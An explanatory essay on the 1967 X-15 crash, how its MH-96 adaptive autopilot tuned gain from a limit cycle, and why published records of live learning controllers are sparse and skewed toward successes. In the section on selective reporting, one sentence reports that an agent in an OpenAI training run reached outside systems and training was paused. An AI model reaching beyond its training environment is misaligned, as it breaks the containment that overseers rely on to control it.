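On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies this as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The controller was learning in the live feedback loop while the plant it controlled was changing very quickly.

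#### How the autopilot adapted

An aircraft's control surfaces have more effect at high dynamic pressure $\bar q$, which is half the air density times the square of the speed. Suppose moving a control surface by $\delta$ produces a turning effect of $c\,\bar q\,\delta$, where $c$ is a constant. If the autopilot sets $\delta=-Ke$ for an error $e$, the strength of the feedback is $cK\bar q$. To keep that strength constant, the gain $K$ has to halve whenever the dynamic pressure doubles.

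The X-15's autopilot, the Honeywell MH-96, adjusted the gain $K$ without measuring dynamic pressure. Instead, it monitored a limit cycle, a steady oscillation that the feedback loop itself sustains, as Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*. A small limit cycle meant that the gain was close to the highest the aircraft could tolerate, and a larger one meant that the gain should come down.

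Learning from the oscillation makes good use of a signal that is always available, but the aircraft has to operate constantly close to instability. The oscillation is also the warning of danger, so if the gain comes down too slowly, the learning rule and its protection fail together.

#### The last minutes

The flight's problems began long before the autopilot's oscillation. In Barshi, Statler and Orr's slides, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the telemetry becomes erratic about a minute after launch, then malfunction lights come on and the ground reports a control problem. Investigators later considered this electrical disturbance one of the contributing factors. The slides also list a lack of required environmental testing as a latent cause, meaning a weakness that existed before the flight.

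Adams continued to a peak altitude of about 81 km. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about Mach 5. The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument display and possible vertigo. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board recommended medical screening for vertigo and a heading display in the ground control room. Without that display, the people on the ground could not easily correct the pilot's mistake.

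The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) reports that the adaptive system made the X-15 oscillate in pitch as it fell into thicker air, and that the growing aerodynamic forces broke it apart. The timeline by Barshi and colleagues puts the start of the limit-cycle instability at 10:34:37 and the start of the break-up at 10:34:54, 17 seconds later.

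At those heights, air density doubles about every 5 km of descent. If an aircraft descends at 800 m/s with a constant airspeed, the dynamic pressure doubles about every six seconds and rises sevenfold in 17 seconds. By this rough calculation, the gain would have had to fall to a seventh of its starting value in that time, which leaves very little room for time-scale separation.

#### How much adaptation contributed

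In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in a simulation with detailed models of the aircraft and the MH-96. This supports the view that the autopilot's design contributed to the final oscillation. They also used later theory to design an adaptive controller with a stability proof. This controller might have prevented the oscillation, but it would not have corrected the electrical fault or the pilot's misreading of the display.

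Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) reconstructed the flight data and simulated the adaptive system. They link the accident to interactions among the aircraft's systems and oversights in the pilot interface's design, as well as to the control system's anomalous behaviour. Adaptation seems to have contributed late in the sequence of events, since the aircraft was already in serious trouble when the oscillation began. A better control system might still have given Adams a chance to recover.

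The flight statistics do not show whether adaptation affected safety. The X-15 programme made 199 flights with one fatal accident, which occurred on the 65th flight of the aircraft with the adaptive autopilot. If adaptation had made no difference to safety, the probability of the one accident happening to that aircraft would still have been 65/199, or about one in three. That aircraft also flew many of the highest missions, so its record is not directly comparable with those of the others.

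A fixed gain was not an obvious solution either, because a gain suited to thin air can be several times too high in the denser air lower down. A controller that set the gain from measured air pressure would have needed no learning, but it would have depended on accurate air measurements during a violent descent. The MH-96 was also an early design. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes the adaptive systems that NASA evaluated in flight as experimental or prototype equipment whose performance nobody had seriously tried to optimise. The accident shows the danger of relying on a learning rule to detect its own failure, but it is weak evidence against adaptive control in general.

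### A small and selective record

Rawat's table of field deployments covers nine areas, including video recommendations, advertising auctions and warehouse stock, but only building cooling involves continuous control of physical equipment. The table omits the distillation column at Yokkaichi, so it is not a complete count of industrial uses, but it suggests how few cases researchers can study in detail.

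These cases mostly come from settings where mistakes do relatively little harm. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that learning on real systems was relatively rare and mainly limited to low-risk settings such as building energy management. Researchers working on power grids mostly use simulations. The column and the cooling plants also respond slowly enough for operators or simple programs to step in, so their success is weak evidence about how live learning would work on a machine that can destroy itself within seconds.

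Successes are also more likely to reach the public. A company that saves energy can advertise the result, but one that switches a learner off after a month has little reason to write a paper. If 20 plants tried the same method, 10 abandoned it and only the 10 successful ones published, readers would see ten successes and no failures. Failures tend to become public when they are serious or hard to hide, as the X-15 accident was. The separation between training and the live world failed in a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, when an agent in a training run reached outside systems. The company said it had paused training.

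The published accounts of the cooling plants and the column also leave out most of what an engineer would need to judge the separating layers. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the predicted constraints removed the action the learner would otherwise have chosen, or how often control returned to the conventional program. Yokogawa does not report how often the rule-based limits changed a valve setting. Operators could record all of this without added risk. The records would show whether the policy had learned to stay within the limits or needed the layers to enforce them every day, though they would not prove that the layers prevented accidents.

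Testing a protective measure by loosening or removing it is easier for a digital service than for a chemical plant, which cannot reasonably switch off its interlocks to see how much they help. YouTube's video recommender uses capped weights to learn from older policies' data, and Rawat reports that a live measure of performance worsened by 0.5% when engineers loosened the cap.
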